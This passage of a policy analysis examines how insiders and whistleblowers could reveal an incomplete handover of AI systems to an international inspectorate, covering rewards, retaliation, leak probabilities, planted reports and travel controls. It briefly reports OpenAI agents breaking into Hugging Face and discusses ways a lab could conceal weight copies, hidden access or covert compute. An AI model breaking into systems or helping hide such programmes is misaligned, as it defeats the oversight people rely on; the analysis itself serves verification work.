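Anonymity is also becoming harder to keep. AIWI describes how OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents. The team gave it news articles, and it compared them with internal material to identify who had access to the leaked information. If an inspectorate quoted or paraphrased an informant's report to a laboratory, the laboratory could use that text to search for the informant in the same way. It would be safer for the inspectorate to ask questions that any of several hundred employees could have prompted.

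Others have resigned and spoken under their own names. Lau and colleagues report that an Anthropic researcher's public resignation and warning about existential risk from AI went viral in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling for slower development. People who resign can draw attention to a general danger, but they lose access to the files and colleagues that might reveal a specific violation.

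### The three researchers OpenAI fired

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows that it can be risky for staff to talk even to an outside body their employer has invited in. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company brought in the independent evaluator METR to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August. OpenAI later fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

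ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides of the dispute. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain what the researchers had done.

Korbak said the company had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate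 interests. The researchers also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

These accounts are partly compatible. An employer can authorise contact with an evaluator and still have good reason to object to the disclosure of particular information, such as a security flaw or another company's secrets. But OpenAI has not made public what the researchers shared, so neither outsiders nor colleagues deciding whether to speak to an evaluator can tell whether the company enforced a reasonable rule or used it as a pretext.

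The law would probably not have protected the researchers' contact with METR. California's SB 53 and the proposed federal bill protect reports to public authorities and managers, but METR is a private non-profit. The amendment that Gitau and colleagues suggest would protect METR's staff but not OpenAI employees who spoke to them.

A handover agreement could prevent much of this uncertainty by listing the kinds of information that staff may give the inspectorate and letting a third party decide whether an employee has disclosed more than that. The employee would keep their job and pay until the third party decided. Without such a rule, a laboratory could agree to interviews and then punish employees whose answers it disliked by accusing them of mishandling information.

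Proving retaliation is difficult even in simpler cases. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. California already presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected complaint, unless the employer can show otherwise. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to do the same. This would help people whose employers act quickly, but an employer could avoid the presumption by waiting until the 90 days have passed.

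### Insiders in China

Documented cases from American companies are much easier to find, partly because AIWI tracks them and American journalists cultivate sources there, so the difference is weak evidence of how often Chinese insiders speak. In one public Chinese example, from July 2025, an anonymous author claiming to work at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab posted a statement on the code-sharing site GitHub, alleging that colleagues had copied competitors' models and presented them as versions of Huawei's own model, Pangu. Huawei had already denied building the model on a competitor's. Nobody has publicly confirmed the author's identity, but the allegation concerned where a model had come from, which a custodian would want to know.

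In 2019 China's State Council called for generous rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious violations by companies, but those reports go to Chinese authorities. Supplying state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation is a serious crime, and officials have wide discretion over what counts as secret. A Chinese engineer might therefore be able to report a company for hiding a model from the government, but would take a far greater risk by telling an international inspectorate that the government itself was hiding one.

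### What the securities programme shows about rewards

The reward programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties, but only if the penalties exceed $1 million. According to Beri and Baker, the programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. Its largest award, in 2023, was nearly $279 million.

In the 2024 financial year, the programme received about 24,980 reports and awarded a total of about $255 million to 47 people. The ratio of about one award recipient to 500 reports doesn't measure how many reports were true. Cases take years, so most of the awards relate to earlier reports, and a true report may lead to no penalty or a small one. Two people sent in more than 14,000 of the reports, which inflates the number of reports. The remaining 11,000 or so are still a heavy load for a team that Beri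 and Baker put at 30 to 50 people.

An inspectorate at Larkfield would face far fewer reports. Even if a tenth of the 2,000 staff sent one each, ten investigators would have only 20 apiece. A worldwide programme open to anyone would be closer to the SEC's situation, and a government could deliberately flood it with reports, as Portnoy feared.

Some evidence suggests that financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, where they can often claim a share of the money recovered for the government, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The researchers found no evidence that the stronger incentive led to more frivolous lawsuits. Money may not explain the whole gap,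 since billing records may also make healthcare fraud easier to document.

Beri and Baker cite Niklas Wallmeier's review of experiments, which also found that rewards make people more likely to report. Results are mixed on whether money weakens moral motives. In the 30 case studies, just one person might have acted purely for money, but only four used procedures that could have paid them. The sample therefore cannot show what would have happened if rewards had been widely available.

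Beri and Baker argue that false reports do little to weaken compliance as long as they rarely succeed. If they often succeeded, a company could expect punishment whether or not it followed the rules, and would have less reason to follow them. This argument suits financial penalties, which a regulator imposes after a long investigation. But in a handover, a false report can cause harm before anyone has judged it, for instance by setting off an intrusive search or convincing a rival government that it has been cheated.

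Rewards could also tempt insiders to plant evidence, a particular problem with model weights. Falsifying a company's accounts takes many people, but one engineer with the right permissions could copy the weights, hide them on a company server and claim a reward for finding them. Before paying, inspectors would need evidence of who made the copy and who ordered it. They could reduce the temptation by paying most for information about the people responsible and much less for the location of a file.

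### Competing with AI researchers' pay

Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. The equity vests over time and employees can sell it only at certain points, so someone who loses their job may also lose equity worth several years' salary. American courts have not settled whether compensation for retaliation includes unvested equity, and Gitau and colleagues want the bill to state that it does.

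Even this would not fully protect an informant. If reporting a hidden programme halved the company's value, an informant whom the law protected from dismissal would still lose half the value of their shares. Colleagues would suffer the same loss, which would add to the social pressure to keep quiet.

A rough calculation shows how large a reward might have to be. Suppose an insider who speaks has a probability *h* of losing their career at the top laboratories, which would cost them *L*, and a true report has a probability *q* of earning a reward *R*. Considering money alone, the insider breaks even if *qR* = *hL*.

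An engineer who earns $557,000 a year and could earn $250,000 elsewhere would lose about $3 million over ten years by moving, and might lose another $2 million in equity. If *h*, the chance of career harm, is one half, close to the rate in Beri and Baker's sample, her expected loss is $2.5 million. With a one in five chance of being paid, she would need a reward of $12.5 million, slightly more than Szilard's tax-free million of 1961, which would be worth roughly $11 million today. Under the SEC's percentages, a reward that size would require a penalty of between about $42 million and $125 million, which a large AI company could pay.

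Rewards on this scale would not be enough for the most sought-after researchers. Beri and Baker mention a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Meta offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. On the same assumptions, someone with that much to lose would need $250 million, nearly as much as the SEC's largest award. Beri and Baker suggest paying AI informants more than 30 per cent of the penalty unless penalties are very high, but always less than the whole penalty, because otherwise a company and an informant could arrange a violation together and split the profit.

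Many people would probably speak for less than these sums, because most whistleblowers also have moral reasons to do so. An inspectorate need not recruit the most expensive researchers either. A storage technician or purchasing clerk may know more than they do about a hidden copy or an extra data centre, and has less to lose.

Making payment more certain may also be cheaper than offering more. If the engineer's chance of being paid rose from one in five to four in five, the reward she needed would fall from $12.5 million to about $3.1 million. An inspectorate could achieve some of this increase by publishing fixed amounts for particular kinds of information and putting the money in an independent account before the handover. A fixed fund would also work when the violator is a government, which is unlikely to pay a penalty that an informant could share in.

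## What insiders could and could not reveal about an incomplete handover

Rewards and legal protection can make each insider more likely to speak, but an inspectorate's chance of hearing about a violation also depends on how many people know about it. If *n* people know and each independently has probability *p* of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, the formula applied earlier to Melman's missile workers.

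Suppose 200 people at Larkfield know about a violation, and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in the first year. The chance that all of them stay silent is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent, so the chance of at least one report is about 87 per cent. The chance of a report falls to about 18 per cent if only 20 people know, or if 200 people know but each has only a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting. When each person's chance of reporting (*p*) is small, the result depends almost entirely on *p* times the number of people who know (*n*), so telling a tenth as many people protects a secret about as well as choosing people who are a tenth as likely to talk.

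These values of *p* are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often AI staff report violations. If a violation continues, the chance that someone will have reported it grows each year. Twenty people who each have a 1 per cent chance of reporting per year would have about a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one report within five years.

### Grimes's estimate of how often secrets leak

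Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate *p*, the chance that one participant exposes a secret in a given year, deliberately or by accident. He wanted to show that popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings, would need too many participants to have stayed secret. He assumed that each of three real conspiracies had at least an even chance of failing by the time it came to light, then used its size and duration to work out the lowest *p* consistent with that assumption.

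| Conspiracy | People counted | Years to exposure | Lowest *p* per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the internet surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed | 30,000 | 6 | 4 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4 in a million |
| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Even the highest of these rates is about a fortieth of the 1 per cent in the Larkfield example. At the highest rate, a secret known to 200 people would have about a 5 per cent chance of coming out within a year and a 21 per cent chance within five. At the lowest rate, the chance within five years would be 0.4 per cent.

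Grimes concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more soon become untenable, but by his figures small ones can last much longer. At his lowest leak rate, 125 people could keep a secret for a century with only a 5 per cent chance of exposure. He thought that lasting secrecy probably owed more to small numbers than to unusually discreet people. Three people hiding a copy of model weights would be far below any threshold he considered.

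Critics have attacked the headcounts in particular. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, pointed out that the figure for PRISM is the entire staff of the National Security Agency, including the janitors. Robbins thought the true number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. Grimes deliberately chose high figures so that his estimate of *p* would be a minimum, but the choice greatly affects the estimate. If 300 people knew about PRISM, the same calculation gives a *p* of about 0.04 per cent a year, and if 30 knew, about 0.4 per cent.

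The choice of cases biases the estimate the other way. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only conspiracies that came to light. Secrets still being kept would lower the average, but nobody can count them. Grimes acknowledged this bias and thought that his high headcounts more than made up for it. Nobody can check whether they do, and three cases would be too few to establish a general value of *p* anyway.

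Grimes's formula also contained a mathematical error. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that, for groups whose members gradually die, the formula made the cumulative chance of exposure fall over time, which is impossible. Grimes accepted the point, and his later paper *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses a formula that adds up the changing risk correctly. The error does not affect his results for groups of constant size, including all those given here.

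Hagen discusses a criticism by the philosopher M Dentith, who argues that none of the three people who exposed these conspiracies had taken part in them. Snowden, Peter Buxtun and Frederic Whitehurst all came across the wrongdoing through their jobs. The *n* in the formula should therefore include people who might discover a violation by chance as well as those who carry it out. This helps an inspectorate, because a violator can select its accomplices for loyalty but has less control over which storage technician notices a strange file.

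However, a report is useful only if somebody acts on it. Between 1992 and 1997, Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors at the FBI, who ignored them. Hagen also cites the philosopher David Coady's observation that many conspiracies need to stay secret only until they have served their purpose. If a laboratory kept a copy of its weights for a year to build a better model, a confession in the second year would come too late to prevent that.

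### Why insiders do not decide independently

The formula assumes that people decide independently whether to report, but colleagues share managers, beliefs and fears. Suppose 200 people know about a violation, and there is a one in ten chance that the group is disaffected. Each person in a disaffected group has a 10 per cent chance of reporting, while nobody in a loyal group ever would. The average chance per person is still 1 per cent. But the chance of at least one report is only about 10 per cent, rather than the 87 per cent given by the formula, because a report now depends almost entirely on whether the group is disaffected.

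Violators can choose people who are likely to stay loyal. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the screening that a secret American AI project would probably need, including checks of criminal and financial records, interviews with friends and family, and perhaps a polygraph test. These checks would be meant to keep out spies, but they would also tend to exclude people with divided loyalties who might talk to an inspectorate. Screening would also limit whom the project could hire. By one measure, nearly half of top AI researchers come originally from China, and according to the article, an American project probably could not clear many of them.

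An international ban on frontier AI research would change who was willing to join a hidden programme. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. With fewer people available, a hidden programme should be slower. But those who joined despite the risk of prison would probably be unusually committed, and they would incriminate themselves by reporting the programme.

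Recruiting researchers for a secret project would create other witnesses. Hagen cites a study of accounting fraud which notes that someone invited to join a conspiracy may report it. If a violator had to approach 40 researchers to recruit 20, the 20 who refused would also know something, and they would not have been selected for loyalty to the project. If each had a 5 per cent chance of reporting the approach, the chance of at least one report would be about 64 per cent. Scher also lists sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters for a secret project. These could make genuine recruiters more cautious, because anyone they approached might suspect a trap and report the approach.

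Fear also spreads through a group. More than half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample suffered retaliation, and colleagues who watch one person lose her job may all become less willing to speak. Shared alarm could have the opposite effect. Scher and colleagues suggest that people working on a secret project may be afraid of superintelligence. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in a CIA journal, Mulligan (2026) advises intelligence officers that many potential sources feel conflicted about their work on AI. An accident or an alarming test result might therefore prompt several people to come forward in the same week after years of silence.

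Compartmentation reduces the number of people who can report anything useful, as it would have among Melman's missile workers, but the others may still let fragments slip. The Manhattan Project, which divided its work strictly, led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Yet most Americans learned of the bomb only when their government used it. A fragment is much more useful to an inspectorate that can compare it with others than to someone who hears it alone.

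### Comparing the four ways to fall short

The four ways a handover can be incomplete differ greatly in how many people must know about them. The table gives illustrative numbers for Larkfield, and the chance of at least one report in a year if each person decides independently whether to report.

| What Larkfield keeps | People who know | Chance if *p* is 1% | Chance if *p* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
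| A copy of the weights | 3 | 3% | 0.3% |
| Hidden access to the transferred systems | 6 | 6% | 0.6% |
| A research team | 20 | 18% | 2% |
| An undeclared data centre | 200 | 87% | 18% |

Insiders and instruments support each other best in the search for **undeclared data centres**. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify AI agreements, reports that 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. It estimates that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Hiding a site equivalent to 100,000 H100s would be difficult but not impossible, according to the review, which recommends whistleblower programmes to help find such sites.

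The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has made a similar estimate for Plan A, its proposed agreement between the United States and China. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *additional research for plan a*, China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without leaving unambiguous evidence, if it began a year before the deal. The team says it remains very uncertain about covert projects.

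With so little computing power, a hidden programme would be slow. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project calculates that a programme with about 1.5 per cent of the chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. This assumes that the rest of the agreement holds and that the programme gets no better chips or methods from elsewhere. Insiders would have many chances to speak in that time. With 200 people and a *p* of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one report over ten years is about 86 per cent, although this treats both the people and the years as independent, which they are not.

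**A research team** is harder to find, but its work leaves traces that members can describe. Scher notes that researchers benefit from recording their ideas and experiments, so an informant may be able to tell inspectors what documents to look for. He also suggests that organisations regularly submit statements from at least five employees in different divisions, each declaring that no prohibited research is under way or planned. A laboratory with a secret team would have to find signatories who knew nothing about it or persuade others to lie, which would let more people into the secret.

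Such statements would do little to reveal **a copy of the weights**, because almost everybody at Larkfield could honestly sign one. Instruments are also weak at detecting a stored copy, and insiders would do little to make up for that weakness here, as they are supposed to. An inspectorate's best opportunity may come later, when someone wants to use the copy. Running it for many users, or training a successor from it, would require chips and staff, making the secret more like those in the lower rows of the table. Small-scale use would not have this effect, as Baker and colleagues recognised.

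**Hidden access** also involves few people on the side handing over the systems, but the custodian now has those systems. Its engineers, including 90 of Larkfield's specialists, can look for unexplained connections or behaviour even if nobody confesses. A former colleague who remembers an unusual maintenance arrangement could still save them months of searching.

The table also assumes that staff know which models their employer has. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that the first laboratory to build an AI as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task would, by default, keep it secret for some months. Only a few isolated teams, the leadership and security staff would know what the laboratory's latest systems could do. If a handover took place during those months, most of Larkfield's 2,000 employees could sincerely confirm an inventory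 that left out the most important model. Inspectors would therefore learn more from the people who allocate computing power between teams than from many interviews with staff who never had access.

### Whether AI leaves fewer witnesses

Nearly all these estimates assume that large projects need many people, which may become less true as AI does more of the work. According to Scher, leading AI companies are trying to automate the work of their own engineers and researchers. Humans are still important to that work, but he expects this to change substantially within several years.

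Even then, a hidden programme would probably need somebody who understood what it was doing. But one person may be able to direct many AI systems at once, so the programme would not necessarily need a large team. Staff numbers will probably fall less at the data centre, where people still have to install machines and repair the power supply.

Suppose a hidden training programme once needed 150 researchers and engineers, plus 50 people to build and run its data centre. If AI reduced the 150 to 15, the total would fall from 200 to 65. If each person had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the programme in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would drop from 87 to about 48 per cent. The real drop could be larger, because a violator that needs only 15 researchers can select them much more carefully for loyalty, and the people at the data centre may not know what it is for.

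AI systems trained to report violations, as Baker and colleagues suggest, could conceivably replace some of the missing witnesses. Scher and Thiergart discuss designing AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of substantial research, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. Scher adds that intensively monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensively monitoring people.

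The independence problem would be even worse with AI informants, because copies of one model have the same training, while engineers have different histories. If an instruction or a change to the weights stops one copy from reporting, it will probably stop all of them, so in the formula a thousand copies are closer to one witness than to a thousand.

### What a report and a silence are worth

An inspectorate also has to decide how much to believe a report when one arrives. Bayes' rule gives the answer if it can estimate three things: how likely cheating was beforehand, how often cheating leads to a report, and how often an honest handover leads to one anyway, through error or malice. Suppose that these are 5, 60 and 20 per cent. In 1,000 such handovers, the results would be:

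| | At least one report | No report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| No cheating | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Of the 220 handovers that produce a report, 30 involve cheating, so a report raises the probability of cheating from 5 to about 14 per cent. Of the 780 that produce none, 20 involve cheating, so the absence of a report lowers the probability to about 2.6 per cent. If an inspectorate imposed penalties whenever it received a report, it would punish an honest laboratory in 190 of the 220 cases. If it also treated the absence of a report as proof of compliance, it would miss two fifths of the cheats.

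The 60 per cent figure is reasonable for a large violation but not for a hidden copy. Suppose only three people knew of the copy, and each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. With the same 20 per cent rate of false reports, a general allegation of cheating would raise the probability that Larkfield had kept a copy from 5 per cent to only about 5.6 per cent. If the inspectorate interviewed 2,000 people and heard no allegation, the probability would fall only to about 4.9 per cent.

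A report with specific details is more useful because the inspectorate can check it. Suppose an informant names a building, and a search there would find good evidence in 70 per cent of cases where the laboratory had cheated and 2 per cent of cases where it had not. If the probability of cheating is 14 per cent after the report, finding such evidence would raise it to about 85 per cent. Finding nothing would lower it to about 4.6 per cent, slightly below its level before the report. The report is therefore useful mainly because it shows the inspectorate where to search.

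Nuclear inspectors already work roughly this way. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), international inspectors looking for secret facilities combine voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies with their own limited information, and investigate once they have identified a suspect site. They investigate much more often under agreements that give them wider access, because inspections then face lower political obstacles. An AI inspectorate would be unable to follow up most of its tips if it had to go through a diplomatic dispute to enter a single building.

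A second informant helps only if his report is independent of the first. With the same figures, two independent reports would raise the probability of cheating to about 32 per cent. If the second informant only repeats what he heard from the first, the probability should stay at 14 per cent.

### Planted reports

Some false reports would be deliberate. A rival might accuse Larkfield of cheating to get inspectors into its buildings, and a laboratory that was cheating might want to hide a true report among false ones. Suppose planted reports are equally likely whether or not anyone has cheated, and are common enough that half of all honest handovers produce at least one report. A report would then raise the probability of cheating only from 5 to about 7 per cent. Silence would change the probability by as much as before, but would be much rarer.

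AI makes convincing fabrications easier to produce. Mulligan, a former CIA officer now at RAND, warns that a fabricator can give a language model an organisation's names, structure and past work and receive plausible reports to sell. Curveball needed a chemical engineer's knowledge to invent his mobile laboratories, and someone with much less could now attempt something similar. Fabricators can also make supporting photographs and documents, which Mulligan says used to require an intelligence agency's help. Vanunu's photographs from inside Dimona would be weaker evidence today unless something else supported them.

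Intelligence services also have to deal with "dangles", people the other side sends to pose as informants. A dangle could lead inspectors to an empty building, which might make them take the next report less seriously. The inspectorate could reduce this danger by judging each report on its own details. It could also confirm that an informant had the job and access they claimed, which nobody on the American side did with Curveball until after the invasion.

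Mulligan nevertheless expects human sources to become more important. He argues that AI will make satellite images and intercepted messages cheap for everyone, so any advantage will come from what only people can supply. AI will also flood electronic sources with false material. He imagines a country that generates ten fake telephone calls for every real one. An eavesdropper could not tell which were real, but a person inside the organisation might know. After a handover, an engineer who had run a training job could tell inspectors whether the log they had received was genuine.

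Mulligan's argument about cheap technology fits an inspectorate less well than an intelligence service. A spy agency wants to know more than its rivals, but an inspectorate only needs to know whether Larkfield has complied, so cheap satellite images help it even if everybody else has them. His argument about false material applies to both. He also accepts that human intelligence as a whole will be less valuable if fewer people have access to the relevant information, though he thinks what remains could still be decisive.

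AI may also make those people harder to meet. Mulligan describes how security services can use AI to search camera footage automatically for suspicious encounters, a task that once required teams of people. An engineer who secretly met an inspector would run a growing risk, which strengthens the case for the routine visits that Baker and colleagues propose.

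## The costs of duties to report, compelled interviews and tracking researchers

Routine visits to an inspectorate protect informants only because everyone has to attend, including the great majority who have nothing to report. Most ways of learning more from insiders impose a similar burden, which grows as the measures become more compulsory.

### From a right to report to limits on travel

| Measure, from least to most coercive | What people must do | Who bears most of the cost | Right at stake |
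|---|---|---|---|
| Protected right to report | Nothing | The informant, and anyone wrongly accused | Reputation of the accused |
| Rewards | Nothing | Colleagues whom someone may accuse for money | Privacy at work |
| Duty to report | Speak about colleagues or face a penalty | Everyone who might know of a violation | Silence |
| Compelled interviews | Attend and answer questions | Everyone on the interview list | Silence and privacy |
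| Register of key researchers | Let an outside body record where they work | The listed specialists and their families | Privacy, and sometimes safety |
| Limits on travel or employment | Stay in a country or out of a field | The listed specialists, suspected or not | Movement and choice of work |

The duty to report changes the most because it makes silence an offence. An engineer who sees one odd file transfer has to decide whether it was a violation, and it is safer for her to report it even if she doubts that it was. American financial firms face a similar choice because they must report suspicious transactions. They filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 financial year, partly because they can be penalised for missing a guilty customer but rarely are for reporting an innocent one.

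A treaty duty to report can also conflict with a country's secrecy law. Unless the government changes that law, an insider commits a crime whether they speak or stay silent. The journalists in the Weimar treason trials did not face this conflict, because they could legally have said nothing.

Compelled interviews can force people to incriminate themselves. British law once obliged Ernest Saunders, a former chief executive of Guinness, to answer government inspectors' questions about a takeover, and prosecutors then read his answers to a jury. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1996 that this had made his trial unfair. Inspectors could still demand answers after the ruling, but prosecutors could no longer use them in that way. An inspectorate could work within this limit, since its aim is mainly to find a hidden copy or data centre.

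Limits on travel and employment are the hardest on people and give inspectors the least information. They may stop know-how from reaching a hidden programme, but they do not reveal one. If Larkfield's 30 departing specialists confirmed their employer every six months for two years, each would file four short reports. A ban on leaving the country could prevent the same people from taking their next job, and inspectors would still have to ask what they were working on.

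### What dense informing did to East Germany

A duty to report makes every member of a group a potential informer on the others. East Germany offers some of the best evidence of how widespread informing affects a society. Its secret police, the Stasi, had roughly 190,000 unofficial informers in 1989, a little over 1 per cent of the population.

The Stasi may have recruited more informers in places where people were already distrustful or poor, so simply comparing heavily and lightly watched counties would be misleading. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) instead compares neighbouring counties along the borders between the Stasi's regional offices. These offices differed in how heavily they recruited, so counties on either side of a border could have quite different numbers of informers. The paper combines this comparison with an instrumental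 variable, a technique that uses only the differences in spying that come from an outside source, here the regional administration.

They found that denser spying led to persistently lower trust in other people and in institutions after German reunification. The more heavily watched counties also had lower incomes and higher unemployment. In a working paper of the same title, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2016) also reported less social activity and more people moving away throughout the 1990s and 2000s. The design is persuasive as long as neighbouring counties did not differ in some other way that followed the same borders.

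*The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), an early draft, linked denser spying to fewer patents per head, a result that would matter especially to research laboratories. The 2016 paper's summary of findings no longer mentions patents, so this result deserves less weight than the others.

These findings do not carry over directly to a duty to report that applies to a few thousand AI specialists. Stasi informers worked in secret and reported on people's opinions and private lives, and their reports could end someone's career or keep them out of university. A treaty duty would be public and could cover a short list of acts, such as copying weights or buying undeclared chips. It would affect too few people to lower a region's income. The economists compared places with more and fewer informers, so they did not measure the effect of introducing a little informing where there had been none.

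However, informers would be much more common within a laboratory than in East Germany, where about one person in ninety informed. If all 2,000 people at Larkfield had a duty to report, every colleague would be a possible informer. The damage to trust would probably depend on how clearly the agreement defined a violation. If people know that only five specific acts are reportable, they can talk freely about everything else, but they can't if the duty covers any "suspicious conduct".

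### Travel controls on Chinese AI researchers

Governments have already begun to track AI researchers for their own purposes. In early 2025 Chinese authorities told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, according to The Korea Times' *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (2025). Those who visited Western countries had to report their plans beforehand, and afterwards what they had done and whom they had met, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*. Officials worried that travellers might leak information or that foreign governments might detain executives as a bargaining tool.

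Reports emerged in March 2025 that the AI company DeepSeek, which then had about 130 employees, was restricting its staff's travel. The Decoder noted that nobody had confirmed whether the order came from the company or the state.

The controls became much broader in 2026:

- **April.** The government ordered the American company Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China, and stopped Manus's co-founders from leaving the country, according to Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*.
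- **May.** Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that people doing advanced AI work at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. Some had to hand their passports to their employers, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.
- **September.** New border rules took effect on the 15th. Someone whose crimes abroad endanger national security can lose the right to leave China for six months to three years after returning, as ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) explains. Breaking the rules on technology exports can also lead to an exit ban.
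- **Later that month.** The authorities began requiring some AI and chip executives' spouses and children to get approval even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, a summary of Bloomberg's report, adds that this is not a blanket ban, that it is unclear whether all the families face the same rule, and that officials plan to add more people.

The September extension to families is the latest reported change. Chinese officials say the border rules target illegal activity, not ordinary travellers. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) objects that officials can impose a ban on someone for conduct abroad without bringing charges, hearing a defence or going to court. The person may learn of the ban only after coming home.

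In the United States, most comparable controls come with a security clearance. Under a directive in force since 2017, people with clearances must submit an itinerary and usually get approval before private trips abroad, and must report certain contacts with foreigners. American export rules of October 2022 also require citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. Unlike the Chinese researchers, clearance holders accept the conditions of their clearance when they take the job, and they can quit. But if an American laboratory handed its models to the government, many of the staff who moved with them would probably need clearances, which would bring hundreds more insiders under these rules.

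### How these controls keep insiders from inspectors

Suppose an inspectorate invites a Chinese engineer to an interview in Geneva. Her employer holds her passport, and she needs official approval for the trip. Her husband and children may need approval too, so she cannot count on taking them. When she returns, she may have to report whom she met. If she described a hidden programme, officials could decide that she had endangered national security and stop her from leaving again.

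An American with a clearance would have some of the same difficulties. She would have to submit her itinerary and could not legally discuss classified work with the inspectors. Rules written to stop espionage have nearly the same effect as a ban on interviews, so neither government needs to impose one. Iraq's scientists never gave interviews abroad, even though the Security Council had explicitly authorised them.

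Travel controls also weaken tracking. Rotblat's register of scientists relied on noticing when specialists dropped out of view. If a government keeps a hundred leading researchers away from foreign conferences, their absence no longer suggests that any of them has joined a secret project.

An agreement could require governments to approve staff trips to the inspectorate automatically and ban them from asking what anyone said there. A permanent office inside each country would work better, since staff could reach it without a passport. A government could still question staff after their visits, and compliance with the ban would be hard to verify.

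### When a list of scientists becomes a list of targets

In June 2025 Israel killed many Iranian nuclear scientists during a 12-day war. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* identifies 19 people who died. Israel's military named eleven of them as senior nuclear scientists, and nine of those had worked on Iran's nuclear weapons effort before 2004. Much less is known about the other eight. One was the wife of a scientist on the Israeli list, and another, an AI specialist, may have died because he was in a neighbouring building. The attacks also killed many scientists' relatives.

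Attackers had killed six Iranian nuclear scientists before the war, most of them between 2010 and 2012. After one of them, Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, was killed in January 2012, Iran's deputy ambassador to the United Nations alleged a "high suspicion" that the killers had used UN information. He mentioned the Security Council's sanctions list and the IAEA's interviews with Iranian scientists, according to RFE/RL. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran says scientist's killer may have used UN info* reports that he also said Ahmadi Roshan had recently met IAEA inspectors.

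Iranian officials made stronger accusations in July 2025. An adviser to the speaker of parliament said that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, had given scientists' names to Israel (Shafaq News, *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel*, 2025). An Iranian consul alleged that agency staff had also supplied addresses (Singh, *Iran Slams IAEA For Role In Nuke Scientists' Deaths*, 2025). No public evidence has established that inspectors leaked names or addresses.

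Israel had other ways to identify the senior scientists. In 2018 its agents took a large archive of nuclear documents from Tehran, including memos that recorded what named scientists had said at planning meetings in 2003. Many of the scientists also held university posts and published under their own names. Israel could therefore have identified them without a leak, but the archive doesn't explain how it knew where they would be sleeping in 2025.

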